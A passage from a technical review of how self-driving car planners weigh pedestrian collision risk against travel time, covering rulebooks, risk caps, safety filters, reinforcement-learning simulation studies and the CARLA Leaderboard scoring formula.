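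A cap or a tolerance prevents this by making slightly different risks count as equal. The two behave differently only when no option is safe. Suppose the child is already running into the road, and the risk is 10 in 100,000 if the car brakes hard, 11 if it brakes gently and 20 if it doesn't brake. A cap of 2 in 100,000 rules out all three options and leaves the planner with none to choose. A tolerance of the same size is measured from the lowest available risk, so gentle braking ties with hard braking. The planner then chooses gentle braking because it is quicker, which seems wrong in an emergency.

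Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, combines the two in a way that handles this case better. Each objective has an acceptable level of risk γ, and the planner ranks each policy by how far its risk q exceeds that level:

e = max(0, q − γ).

Every policy with a risk at or below γ scores zero, so they tie and the rule ranks them by the next objective. If every policy has a risk above γ, the rule selects the one with the lowest risk. With γ at 2 in 100,000, the car slows for the parked van and brakes hard for the running child.

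A fixed level also prevents circular preferences. Suppose three speeds carry risks of 0, 15 and 30 in a million, and differences within a tolerance of 20 in a million count as ties. Compared in pairs, the middle speed ties with the slowest on risk and beats it on time, and the fastest beats the middle speed in the same way. But the slowest beats the fastest on risk, so the preferences form a circle. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds rule out such circles. The tolerance formula above does too, because it compares every option only with the safest one.

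### Choosing the number

A strict order is attractive because, unlike the other designs, it doesn't require anyone to say how much risk to a child is acceptable. Adding a cap or a tolerance makes that judgement necessary again. If a fleet passes 10,000 vans a day, a cap of 2 in 100,000 permits a collision every five days on average. A developer who finds that intolerable might tighten the cap to 5 in a million. In the example, slowing down would then exceed the cap, so the car would stop at every van. To avoid this, the developer would need an option with less risk, perhaps a lower speed or more room between car and van, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

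The cap also implies how many seconds of delay count as much as one collision, even if the developer never calculates the number. Any cap from 1 in 100,000 up to just under 1 in 10,000 makes the car slow down, and so does treating a collision as equal to between 67,000 and 5.4 million seconds of delay. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell which design the car was using.

The designs can lead to different actions when the delays change. Suppose any delay now means waiting another two minutes for a train at a level crossing ahead. With a collision weighted at 1 million seconds of delay, the weighted sum is now 136 for slowing, 180 for stopping and still 100 for keeping speed. A car that minimizes this sum keeps its speed, and the child's risk rises tenfold because the passenger would lose more time by slowing. A car that follows the cap still slows. This is probably the best reason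 to prefer a cap for anyone who thinks that a passenger's bad luck with a train shouldn't raise the risk to a stranger.

The developer must also choose how to measure risk. An expected value averages over all possible outcomes, and Wongpiromsarn warns that it can hide rare outcomes with severe consequences. One alternative is conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Another is to judge a policy by its single worst outcome. Under that measure, keeping speed and slowing both end in hitting a child and differ only in impact speed, so the car again stops at every van. Wongpiromsarn lets each objective have its own risk measure and threshold, which is flexible but requires the developer to justify both for each objective.

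### Rulebooks

Real driving involves many more than two objectives. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to organise them that they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that assigns a violation score to a complete outcome, including how everyone else on the road moved. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

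The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scored every violation as 1, a car already over the limit would have no reason to keep the excess small. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows as much as possible. No situation counts as impossible in their framework, because a car with only bad options must still choose the least bad.

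A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. Any two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some rule of higher priority. If every rule ranks above or below every other, this is an ordinary lexicographic order.

In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car faces an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. It can stay behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside the lane, or swing out over the lane marking by a shorter or a longer path. The rulebook puts "don't get stuck" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. "Stay in lane" and "leave clearance" are ranked between those two, but not against each other. Staying behind is then the worst path, and the shorter swing beats the longer one, but squeezing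 past and swinging out remain unranked. If a developer later ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car swings out, and with the opposite ranking it squeezes past. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on their planner, and it chose the expected path each time.

That rulebook puts progress first, through a rule against getting stuck, so that the car doesn't wait forever behind a parked vehicle. The same order would be dangerous if the obstacle were a person, because the car would pass too close rather than wait. Whether the order is safe therefore depends on which objects each rule covers.

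Another example ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would be somebody else's. The researchers had the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When fault came first, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. This shows that a priority order can make a crash worse to keep the car blameless. The researchers say the fault-first version fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model based on reasonable assumptions about other road users.

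The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Their example for a robotaxi ranks human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest, and they consider everything in between open to discussion. They think nationwide regulation, not engineers, should set the safety and liability priorities after public debate. The German and British rules described earlier do not set most of these priorities.

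### Computing a ranked plan

The obvious way to plan with ranked objectives is to optimise them one at a time. The planner finds the best achievable score on the top rule, keeps that score as a constraint while optimising the next rule, and continues down the list. This is slow, and the planner optimises each rule without considering those below it.

Halder and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich, the car-parts maker ZF and HTWG Konstanz, replace the sequence with a single number. They write objectives such as "always no collision" and "eventually make progress" as formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. A planner can then calculate how badly a planned path violates each formula. Their measure combines the size of a violation with its duration. If it left out duration, a path that briefly leaves the lane could get the same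 score as one that never returns to it.

They then sort each violation into a small number of intervals. In their main example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collision has two possible values, 0 or 1. Progress has seven, from 0 to 6, and lane keeping has four, from 0 to 3. The total score is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping,

and the lowest total wins. The worst possible scores for progress and lane keeping add up to 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision, so no amount of progress can pay for one. Overtaking and returning to the lane scores 5. Staying behind the vehicle scores 20, and a path that hits something scores 48. In binary, each rule has its own group of digits, so the planner can read the separate scores back from the total.

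The intervals act as a tolerance, since two violations in the same interval tie. However, two almost identical violations on either side of a boundary count as different, and Halder and colleagues show that coarse intervals can reverse the order of two plans. In their tests, finer intervals reduced these errors.

Their planner took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a plan when tested with 12 rules on 1,750 recorded and artificial traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The level-by-level method took 4.9 seconds and found no acceptable plan in 51% of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods' plans were of nearly the same quality. Their planner is faster but still too slow, because it works in steps of 0.2 seconds. The researchers have not tried it on a real car.

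Avoiding collisions ranks second of the 12 rules, after the car's physical limits, and arriving on schedule ranks last. The planner avoids freezing because its collision rule has only two values. Every plan with no predicted collision scores zero, so these plans tie and the lower rules can break the tie. The software predicts collisions by assuming that everything keeps moving at its present velocity. It would therefore predict that a child standing at the kerb stays there, and it would leave out a child hidden behind the van. On the school street, the collision rule would score 20 and 30 km/h the same, though the rules about keeping a distance might not.

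Other planners approximate a strict order with fixed weights. Fixed weights can't reproduce the order exactly when scores vary continuously. Even if a collision counts as much as a delay of 100 million seconds, the car would accept an extra collision risk of 1 in a billion to save a little over a tenth of a second. Fixed weights do work for rules that a plan either satisfies or breaks. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives each rule a constant reward that grows exponentially with its priority. With rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, satisfying the top rule is worth more than satisfying the other three together.

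*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous scores by changing the rules' weights during the calculation. Its planner starts with fairly equal weights and improves the plan in small steps. After each step, it reduces the weight of every lower rule relative to the one above. Continued forever, this would produce a strict order. Because the lower rules count from the start, they can steer the search away from dead ends that a level-by-level search would reach. If the weights shrink too fast, however, the lower rules lose their influence before they have had any effect.

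The researchers compared Lexicographic Descent with the level-by-level planner on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, with other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. The two methods tied in 117. In two of the others, the level-by-level planner drove off the road and stopped there. The researchers then built 15 variants of a scene in which a traffic jam fills the car's lane and another vehicle cuts in ahead. The level-by-level planner stayed behind the jam every time. Lexicographic Descent moved into the free lane in 14 variants and had the better result under the ranking in 13.

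However, a real planner has to stop calculating at some point, and this one stopped after 480 steps. By the published formula, each rule then weighed only about 2.2 times as much as the rule below it. The collision rule, which also covers clearance, weighed about ten times as much as the rule for arriving on time, three places lower. This is far from a strict ranking, which may help to explain why, on average over the 15 variants, Lexicographic Descent did much better on arrival but worse on collision and clearance than the planner that waited.

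Ranking objectives can also stall the training of a learned policy. Qiu and colleagues train a policy by calculating, for each objective, the change to the network that would improve it most. From the changes that make no higher-ranked objective worse, they then choose the one closest to the best change for the lowest-ranked objective. Sometimes the objectives conflict so badly that only a change of zero qualifies, and training stalls. To avoid this, they train on only the top-ranked objectives at each step, choosing at random how many to include. So far they have reported results only for a simple two-dimensional navigation task.

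### Safety filters

A developer can also leave the learned policy unchanged and check its output with a safety filter, like the ones described earlier for hidden obstacles. The filter allows an action if the car will still be able to avoid a collision afterwards. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to what the policy proposed. Like a hard constraint, the filter puts safety first, and the policy can optimize progress within those limits.

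Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which Qiu and colleagues list among the methods that can give formal safety guarantees. The function measures how much safety margin is left. For a child standing in the road at a distance D, a natural choice is the distance left over after the car has stopped:

h = D − vt − v²/(2a),

with v, t and a as in the stopping-distance formula. The car is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows h to shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what remains:

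dh/dt ≥ −κh.

If κ is 1 per second, a car with 10 metres of margin may lose it at up to 10 metres per second, and a car with 2 metres at up to 2 metres per second. A car approaching the child at a steady 30 km/h loses 8.3 metres of margin a second. The filter therefore doesn't change the policy's actions until the margin falls to 8.3 metres, which happens about 17 metres from the child with the delay and braking used earlier. It then makes the car brake progressively. The allowed rate falls to zero as the margin does, so a car that starts out safe stays safe, whatever the policy proposes.

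Like the proofs discussed earlier, this guarantee depends on correct sensing. If the sensors place the child 9 metres away when she is really at 7, a filter that only requires the car to be able to stop in time would allow nearly 30 km/h, and the car would hit her at about 19 km/h. An independent filter protects against a bad policy, but if it uses the same cameras and detection software, it will miss any pedestrian the policy misses.

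A filter can also freeze the car if it assumes, as in the earlier calculation, that a child might run out at 3 m/s. In Halder and colleagues' framework, a plan that deliberately breaks a rule should need approval from a human operator or an automatic checker. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. An operator could let the car cross a lane marking to get round the van, but would have to make the same judgement about risk.

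### The case for weighted sums

Halder and colleagues prefer ranking, but they describe weights as the most common way of setting priorities in motion planning. One reason is that standard optimisation software and most reinforcement learning methods work on a single number and need information about whether a small change to the plan makes that number better or worse. A strict order provides very little of this information, which is why much of the work above converts a ranking back into one score.

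Weighted sums also cope better with uncertain estimates. Suppose the true risk of slowing is 3 in 100,000 instead of 1. A rule that caps risk at 2 in 100,000 switches from slowing to stopping once the estimate is corrected. With a weight of 1 million seconds on the risk, the weighted sum for slowing rises from 16 to 36, still well below the alternatives, so the car still slows. Nobody can measure such small risks precisely, so a rule that responds sharply to small errors in them is a poor basis for driving.

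A cap can also leave a risk in place when removing it would take little time. Suppose the van is about to leave, and stopping takes 7 seconds instead of 60. With a cap of 2 in 100,000, the car slows and drives past, because slowing is allowed and is one second faster than stopping. With the weighted sum, the car stops, because if a collision counts as 1 million seconds of delay, removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth 10 seconds and takes only one. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds behave like the cap, because they assign no value to reducing risk further once it is below the acceptable level. A fleet that used the same weight everywhere would lose the least time possible for a given number of collisions, unlike a fleet that applied a cap at every van.

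The deeper argument is that every policy that moves the car accepts some risk to pedestrians. A developer who declines to state how much risk is acceptable for a given gain in progress has still made that trade-off, and stating it lets a regulator or a pedestrian object to it. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't settle which trade-off is right. It also doesn't answer the complaint about the level crossing, where sparing a passenger inconvenience puts extra risk on somebody who gets nothing in return.

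Weights are also hard to set. Halder and colleagues say that they depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often require the developer to put quantities such as metres and seconds on a common scale. A weighted sum also can't select some sensible options, whatever the weight. If slowing took 56 seconds instead of 6, it would still be quicker than stopping and much safer than keeping speed, and a cap on collision risk of 2 in 100,000 would select it. With a weighted sum, the car would keep its speed at weights below about 600,000 seconds per collision and stop at higher weights.

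Developers can combine ranking with weighting. Rulebooks let them merge rules of equal rank into one weighted score, as Censi and colleagues did in a test where the car had to change lanes before a junction. A car could rank a limit on pedestrian risk first, then weigh comfort against delay within that limit. A six-second delay for the passenger would then be weighed against a smoother ride, and against a child's safety only when developers choose the limit.

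## Simulation: driving policies tested for safety and progress

A developer can work out how a driving rule affects a car passing one parked van. Seeing how it affects a whole trip requires having a car follow the rule, and researchers nearly always do this in simulation first. Most use closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next, unlike in a comparison with a recording. Researchers also have to decide how the simulated pedestrians behave.

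### Collision penalties and permitted actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) compares penalizing collisions with limiting their probability. In the simulation, a car turns left at a junction without traffic lights. A pedestrian may cross at any of three crosswalks, at a speed that varies randomly between 0 and 2 m/s, and another car may approach from either side.

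One policy learned from a weighted sum of rewards and penalties. It earned 1 point for completing the turn, and lost between 1 and 5 points for a collision and up to 0.05 points for each action, which penalized delay. The other policy could choose only from a list of permitted actions. Before training, the researchers calculated the highest probability the car could have of finishing the turn without a collision after taking each action in each situation. They permitted an action if this probability was above 99.99%. The policy then learned to finish as quickly as possible using only those actions. If none qualified, the car took the safest action available.

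Each policy drove 10,000 simulated turns, with these results:

| Scenario | Policy | Turns with a collision | Average time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | Weighted sum | 0.63% | 22.7 |
| One pedestrian | Permitted actions only | 0 | 17.2 |
| One car | Weighted sum | 0.20% | 14.8 |
| One car | Permitted actions only | 0 | 22.4 |
| Car and pedestrian | Weighted sum | 0.96% | 22.2 |
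| Car and pedestrian | Permitted actions only | 0 | 28.5 |

With a car and a pedestrian present, the restricted policy eliminated the collisions but took 28% longer than the weighted-sum policy. With only a pedestrian, it was safer and faster. The weighted-sum policy could have chosen all the same actions, so its slower result in that case suggests that training hadn't found the best policy. A car that picked at random from the permitted actions also had no collisions but took 76 to 87 steps, so the restriction alone was enough to prevent collisions, and learning made the car faster.

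When the collision penalty was raised to 5 points, the weighted-sum car stayed at its starting position. The weights alone don't explain this. With 1 point for finishing and 5 lost for a collision, moving is worthwhile as long as the chance of a collision is below one in six, and the trained policies collided in fewer than one in a hundred turns. More likely, the car crashed so often early in training that it learned to stay put before it learned to drive. If so, training can also cause a car to freeze, even under a rule that weighs progress against safety.

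Even with no collisions in 10,000 turns, the true collision rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, so the test alone can't confirm the 99.99% figure. That figure comes from the calculation, which depends on how the researchers modelled the pedestrian and doesn't cover a child who runs out at 3 m/s.

### Separate objectives for safety and speed

Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated far more pedestrians. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and kept up to 30 pedestrians within 35 metres ahead of the car. The pedestrians walked to random destinations at 0.4 to 1.2 m/s, and up to 80% of them could cross the road.

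The researchers gave their simulated car one neural network for safety and another for speed. The safety network scores four actions (accelerate, slow down, brake hard and hold speed) and keeps those that score close enough to the best. The speed network, which receives only the car's own speed as input, chooses among the remaining actions. Putting safety before speed in this way is a lexicographic order with a tolerance. For comparison, the researchers trained a car on the sum of the safety and speed rewards. They built each design with and without a memory of recent moments.

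In 100 runs in the training environment, the summed-reward cars avoided collisions in 97% and 98% of runs, and the ranked cars in all of them. In two unfamiliar simulated towns, the summed-reward cars avoided collisions in 96% and 98% of runs, and the ranked cars again in all of them. These differences are only two to four runs in a hundred, so they could be due to chance. The ranked cars also stopped less often and drove faster on average. In the unfamiliar towns, for example, the ranked car with memory averaged 5.98 m/s, compared with 5.12 m/s for the summed-reward car with memory.

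The reported average speeds are hard to reconcile with the distances and times. In the unfamiliar towns, the ranked car with memory covered 123 metres in 711 steps of a tenth of a second, or about 1.7 m/s. The reported average presumably leaves out time spent waiting. The same calculation gives about 1.9 m/s for the summed-reward car, so the ranked car was about 7% slower overall. In the training environment, it was about 6% faster. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that putting safety first saved time, though any slowdown was small.

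### Sharing risk between the car and everyone else

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at who bears the risk. Their planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It estimates harm from American crash data, treating pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles.

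The planner first discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, then chooses the remaining path with the lowest weighted sum of penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time. If every path exceeds the limit, it considers only risk until an acceptable path is available again.

The risk cost is a weighted sum that includes the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. A further term gives less weight, though never zero, to people who are responsible for the danger. As an example, Geisslinger and colleagues mention pedestrians who might deliberately run in front of a car because they know it will stop. The researchers switched this term off in their tests because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

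They compared the planner with a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk, in 2,000 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the fairer planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, while the risk to the car was similar or slightly higher. In the simulated crashes, total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under both planners, but there were few crashes to compare. The study gives no travel times, so it doesn't show how distributing risk more fairly affected passengers' trips.

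Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out the same gap and measure progress in their own tests. Their planner can minimise the risk from the car's own perspective, the risk from the perspective of other road users, or the average of the two. The last two options depend on how well others can predict what the car will do. A manoeuvre that looks safe from inside the car may surprise someone in its blind spot.

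The simulations covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios at a T-junction, a merge and a highway. Compared with the selfish setting, averaging the car's perspective with other road users' cut the calculated risk to each of them by 8% to 22% and raised the risk to the car itself by 7% to 9%. At the T-junction, the selfish car travelled 52.3 metres on average and the averaging car 51.7 to 52.0 metres, about 1% less. Considering only other people's risk shortened the distance by 2% to 11% and also put the car in more danger. At the merge and on the highway, the averaging car sometimes travelled further than the selfish one.

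A 1% loss would be a small sacrifice for making other people safer, but the result may not hold on the school street. These scenarios mostly involve vehicles, whose drivers are easier to predict than children. The other traffic also doesn't react to the car, so an oncoming driver who would normally slow down to let it turn won't do so in the simulation.

### Filtering actions with Pr-IQN

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply a ranking of five objectives throughout training. Their method, Pr-IQN, builds on a type of reinforcement learning that predicts the range of future rewards each action could bring, including unusually good and bad ones, instead of a single average. Pr-IQN makes a separate prediction for each objective.

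The order of priority is safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (keeping enough clearance), lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each action combines a target speed with a position in the lane, and a conventional planner turns the chosen action into a path.

To compare actions on safety, the method orders each action's possible outcomes from worst to best and builds an ideal range from the best result any action achieves at each point. It then measures each action's average shortfall from this ideal and drops any action whose shortfall exceeds another's by more than the tolerance. If three actions have shortfalls of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.2, the method drops the third and treats the other two as equally safe. It then compares the remaining actions on risk, then on lane keeping, and so on down the list. An action removed for safety can't return, even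 if it would make excellent progress. If several actions remain at the end, the car picks one at random.

During training, the method applies the same filter when it estimates what an action will lead to, so it doesn't count later progress that would require an action it has ruled out as unsafe.

The researchers trained the policies in CARLA and tested them at three junctions that the cars hadn't encountered before, all without traffic lights. The traffic consisted of other vehicles and stationary obstacles. There were no pedestrians, and the researchers did not report travel time. In the densest traffic, the results were:

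| Policy | Collision | Off road | Success | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 53.8% | 2.6% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| Weighted sum, several networks combined | 48.5% | 1.5% | 49.8% | 65.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 51.2% | 3.2% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 35.3% | 0.7% | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| Ranked only when driving, tolerance 0.2 | 33.5% | 1.3% | 61.2% | 69.3% |

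With a tolerance of 0.2, the ranked policy had about a third fewer collisions than the basic weighted sum, and its success rate was 20 percentage points higher. It still crashed in more than a third of runs, so the result is useful for comparing training methods but provides little evidence about whether the car is safe to use.

Most of the improvement depended on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked policy did barely better than the basic weighted sum and slightly worse than the version with several networks. Ranking safety first wasn't enough at this setting because the loose tolerance let through too many dangerous actions. The researchers expect a strict ranking to be too cautious and freeze the car. They report no results for tolerances between 0 and 0.2, so it is unknown at what point caution starts to reduce trip completion.

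The last row may show a sign of that tradeoff. Applying the ranking when driving but not in training produced the fewest collisions at all three traffic densities. But in the densest traffic, this policy's rates for collision, leaving the road and success add up to only 96%. The other 4% of runs presumably ended with the car stuck or out of time. For the policy that also used the ranking in training, the three rates add up to 99.7%.

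### Training a car together with jaywalkers

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on a 120 m by 120 m map with 12 pedestrians who walk at 1 to 2 m/s. Each pedestrian has a tendency to jaywalk that the car can't observe. The most reckless cross away from the crosswalk about a quarter of the time, and the most cautious never do.

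The car and the pedestrians learn at the same time. The pedestrians follow set routes but learn when to go and when to wait. They lose points for being hit and gain a small bonus for waiting when the car approaches fast. The car's reward is a weighted sum in which it gains 50 points for reaching its goal, loses 50 for a collision, and receives smaller penalties for actions such as speeding near people who are crossing. It earns nothing for stopping, which discourages it from giving way forever.

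Across 500 test runs, the car trained this way reached its goal in 78% and hit someone in 14%. A car trained with pedestrians who never wait reached its goal in 65% and hit someone in 20%. The best hand-written policy, which steered towards the goal at full throttle, reached it in 35% and hit someone in 33%. Adding brakes didn't help, because the policy still couldn't steer around people.

Jaywalkers accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions. Within three metres of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 m/s, close to its top speed of 8.3 m/s, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on crosswalks. It had learned to slow down where people usually cross, but not elsewhere. Slowing beside everything that could hide a pedestrian would presumably reduce this gap but make trips longer, though the study doesn't test this.

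Aryan and colleagues describe the 14% collision rate as a relative result under deliberately difficult jaywalking. Their figures suggest that jaywalking isn't the main difficulty. When they removed it altogether, so that everyone used the crosswalks, the car still hit someone in 15% of runs, compared with 16% at the usual level of jaywalking in the same test. The rate rose to 28% only when half of all crossings were jaywalking.

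### Rewarding the car for following pedestrian rules

In *Traffic Rule-Embedded Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles in Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai put traffic rules into the car's reward. They divided the rules on pedestrians into yielding, slowing and braking, and defined when each applies. Following the rules affects the reward but isn't compulsory, so the reward is still a weighted sum.

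The tests used pedestrian crossings reconstructed from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai. A car trained only to avoid collisions had 7 collisions, while a car trained with rules, including ones for yielding and slowing, had none. The rule-trained car never failed to yield, whereas the human drivers in the recordings failed to yield 102 times. It also scored 37.5% lower than the human drivers on a measure of how long and how far time to collision stays below a danger threshold. Removing the yielding rule led to more of the most serious failures, while the slowing rule mainly helped the car anticipate danger earlier.

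Fu and colleagues describe the car's performance as balanced across safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency, but their summary of the results doesn't include a figure for the time lost. The human drivers failed to yield 102 times, and many of them probably saved a few seconds that an always-yielding car would lose.

A reward's weights can also change as the car drives. In *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), the weight on safety rises and the weight on efficiency falls as the car nears an occupied crosswalk. The simulated car waits until the pedestrians have cleared, then sets off. This avoids delaying passengers when the road is empty, but the car has to recognise the situation correctly, and the weights briefly wavered in one test. If only visible pedestrians trigger the change, it would also do little to protect a child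 hidden behind a van.

### Why safety and completion rise together

In several of these studies, the safer car also completes more trips, but this apparent lack of a trade-off comes largely from how the tests work. Bouton, Deshpande, Aryan and their colleagues all end a run as soon as the car hits someone. A car that crashes therefore fails on both safety and completion, and preventing the crash gives it a chance to finish.

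Abouelazm and colleagues don't state when their runs end, but their figures follow the same pattern. In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 18.5 percentage points and departures from the road by 1.9. Success rose by 20.3 points, nearly the sum of the two decreases.

Their figures for the share of the route covered support this explanation. If successful runs count as 100%, the basic weighted-sum car covered about 22% of the route on average in its failed runs. If a fifth of all runs changed from such failures to successes, average completion would rise by about 16 percentage points. It rose by 13, so fewer crashes are enough to explain the whole gain.

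This effect depends on frequent crashes. Suppose a real car hits someone on one trip in 100,000, and a more careful policy cuts this to one in a million but adds 30 seconds to every trip. Even if every collision ends the trip, completed trips rise only from 99.999% to 99.9999%. On real roads, a safer policy can't make up for slower trips by completing more of them, as it can in a simulation where the other policy crashes half the time.

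The drawback of putting pedestrians first is therefore more likely to be longer travel time. Of these studies, Bouton and colleagues measured this most clearly, finding 28% more time steps than their baseline when both a car and a pedestrian were present. The baseline crashed in fewer than 1% of turns, so runs cut short by crashes had little effect on the comparison. The 28% figure doesn't apply to a whole trip, though, because it covers a single left turn and the two policies would drive alike for long stretches of a trip.

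When runs have a time limit, delays can reduce trip completion. Aryan and colleagues stop each run after 50 seconds. They took the car trained with pedestrians who never wait and tested it among pedestrians who had learned to wait. Collisions fell from 20% to 16%, but the car still reached its goal in only 65% of runs. The share of runs that timed out without a collision rose from 15% to 19%, offsetting the fall in collisions.

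Most of these tests also count collisions without reporting impact speed, so a car that brakes hard before it hits someone scores no better than one that doesn't brake.

### How far the results depend on the simulated pedestrians

Aryan and colleagues' experiment also gives a rough measure of how much the pedestrians matter, because they tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian:

| Car | Pedestrians | Reached goal | Hit someone |
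|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | Learned to wait | 65% | 16% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Never wait | 76% | 16% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Learned to wait | 78% | 14% |

Starting from the first row, changing the pedestrians reduces collisions by 4 percentage points, and so does changing the car. The change in pedestrians therefore accounts for roughly half of the fall from 20% to 14%. With 500 runs, differences of 4 points could be partly due to chance, but the 14% clearly doesn't measure the car's driving alone. The rise in completed trips comes almost entirely from changing the car.

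The simulated pedestrians who learned to wait make it harder to judge whether a car puts pedestrians first. They earn a bonus for holding back when a car approaches fast, so some of the added safety comes from pedestrians giving way to the car. Aryan and colleagues say they are not claiming that real pedestrians behave this way, and they present joint training as a way to produce harder and more realistic tests.

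In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) try to make the simulated pedestrian more realistic. Their pedestrian judges distances imperfectly, tracks at most two approaching vehicles per lane, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to act on a change of mind. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It learns from a reward for crossing, a large penalty for being hit, and small penalties for lost time, close calls and effort.

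The model reproduces ten patterns from studies of real pedestrians. Its simulated pedestrians hesitate more in heavy traffic, for example, and after a long wait they accept gaps they would have refused earlier. They sometimes start to cross and then retreat. If a cautious car slows for a pedestrian who hesitates, each may wait for the other, which delays the passenger in a way that a pedestrian on a fixed path would not.

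In CARLA traffic, 7.5% of the model's attempts to cross ended in a collision, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Wang and colleagues consider their model much closer to human behaviour, but real pedestrians are hit far less often than either. Part of the reason may be that the reward deducts 120 points for being hit and 0.2 points for each second of waiting, so a collision is only as bad as waiting ten minutes. The researchers had also programmed the simulated drivers not to yield to pedestrians.

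A poor pedestrian model can distort a driving test in either direction. CARLA's standard pedestrian was hit about three times as often as the new one in the same traffic, so a test that uses it may make a car look more dangerous than it is. Wang and colleagues also warn that scripted pedestrians may never expose a car to hesitation, false starts or sudden retreats, which may make it look safer than it is. Their own model covers only a single person on a marked crosswalk, without jaywalking or responses to traffic lights. It doesn't yet include the child behind the van, and they haven't used it to compare driving policies.

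In *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis by a different researcher at the University of Leeds, Wang (2026) does test complete driving software with two kinds of simulated pedestrian. The vehicle braked more smoothly for a human-like pedestrian than for CARLA's rule-based one, and the human-like pedestrian chose gaps in traffic more realistically. The same software can therefore appear smoother or jerkier depending on which simulated pedestrian is crossing. This also affects near-miss counts, which some researchers base on hard braking.

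Comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than the collision rates, because every policy in a study usually faces the same pedestrians. But a policy that does best among pedestrians who walk at random may not do best among those who watch the car and respond. When Wang, Ebel and colleagues continued training their simulated pedestrian among slower cars that yielded more, it hesitated less, ran less and crossed more directly. Real pedestrians might adapt in the same way to a fleet of cautious cars. They would then clear the road sooner, but they might also step out more often. A test in which pedestrians never adapt can't show which effect would matter more for the passenger's travel time.

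## Simulation: what benchmark scores charge for hitting a pedestrian

These studies used different roads, pedestrians and measures, so their results can't be used to rank different teams' cars. Public benchmarks allow such rankings by giving every team the same test and scoring formula. One of the most widely used is the CARLA Leaderboard, which runs each team's software on secret routes in the CARLA simulator and ranks the teams by a single number, the driving score. Whoever writes such a formula has to decide how to weigh progress along the route against hitting a pedestrian.

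### The CARLA Leaderboard formula

According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, a car's driving score on a route is

R × 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …),

where R is route completion in percent, n₁ is the number of infractions of the first type, c₁ is the penalty coefficient for that type, and so on. The overall score is the average across all routes. The last column below applies the formula to a car that finishes its route with one infraction.

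| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for finishing with one |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 | 59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 | 63 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 | 71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 | 71 |
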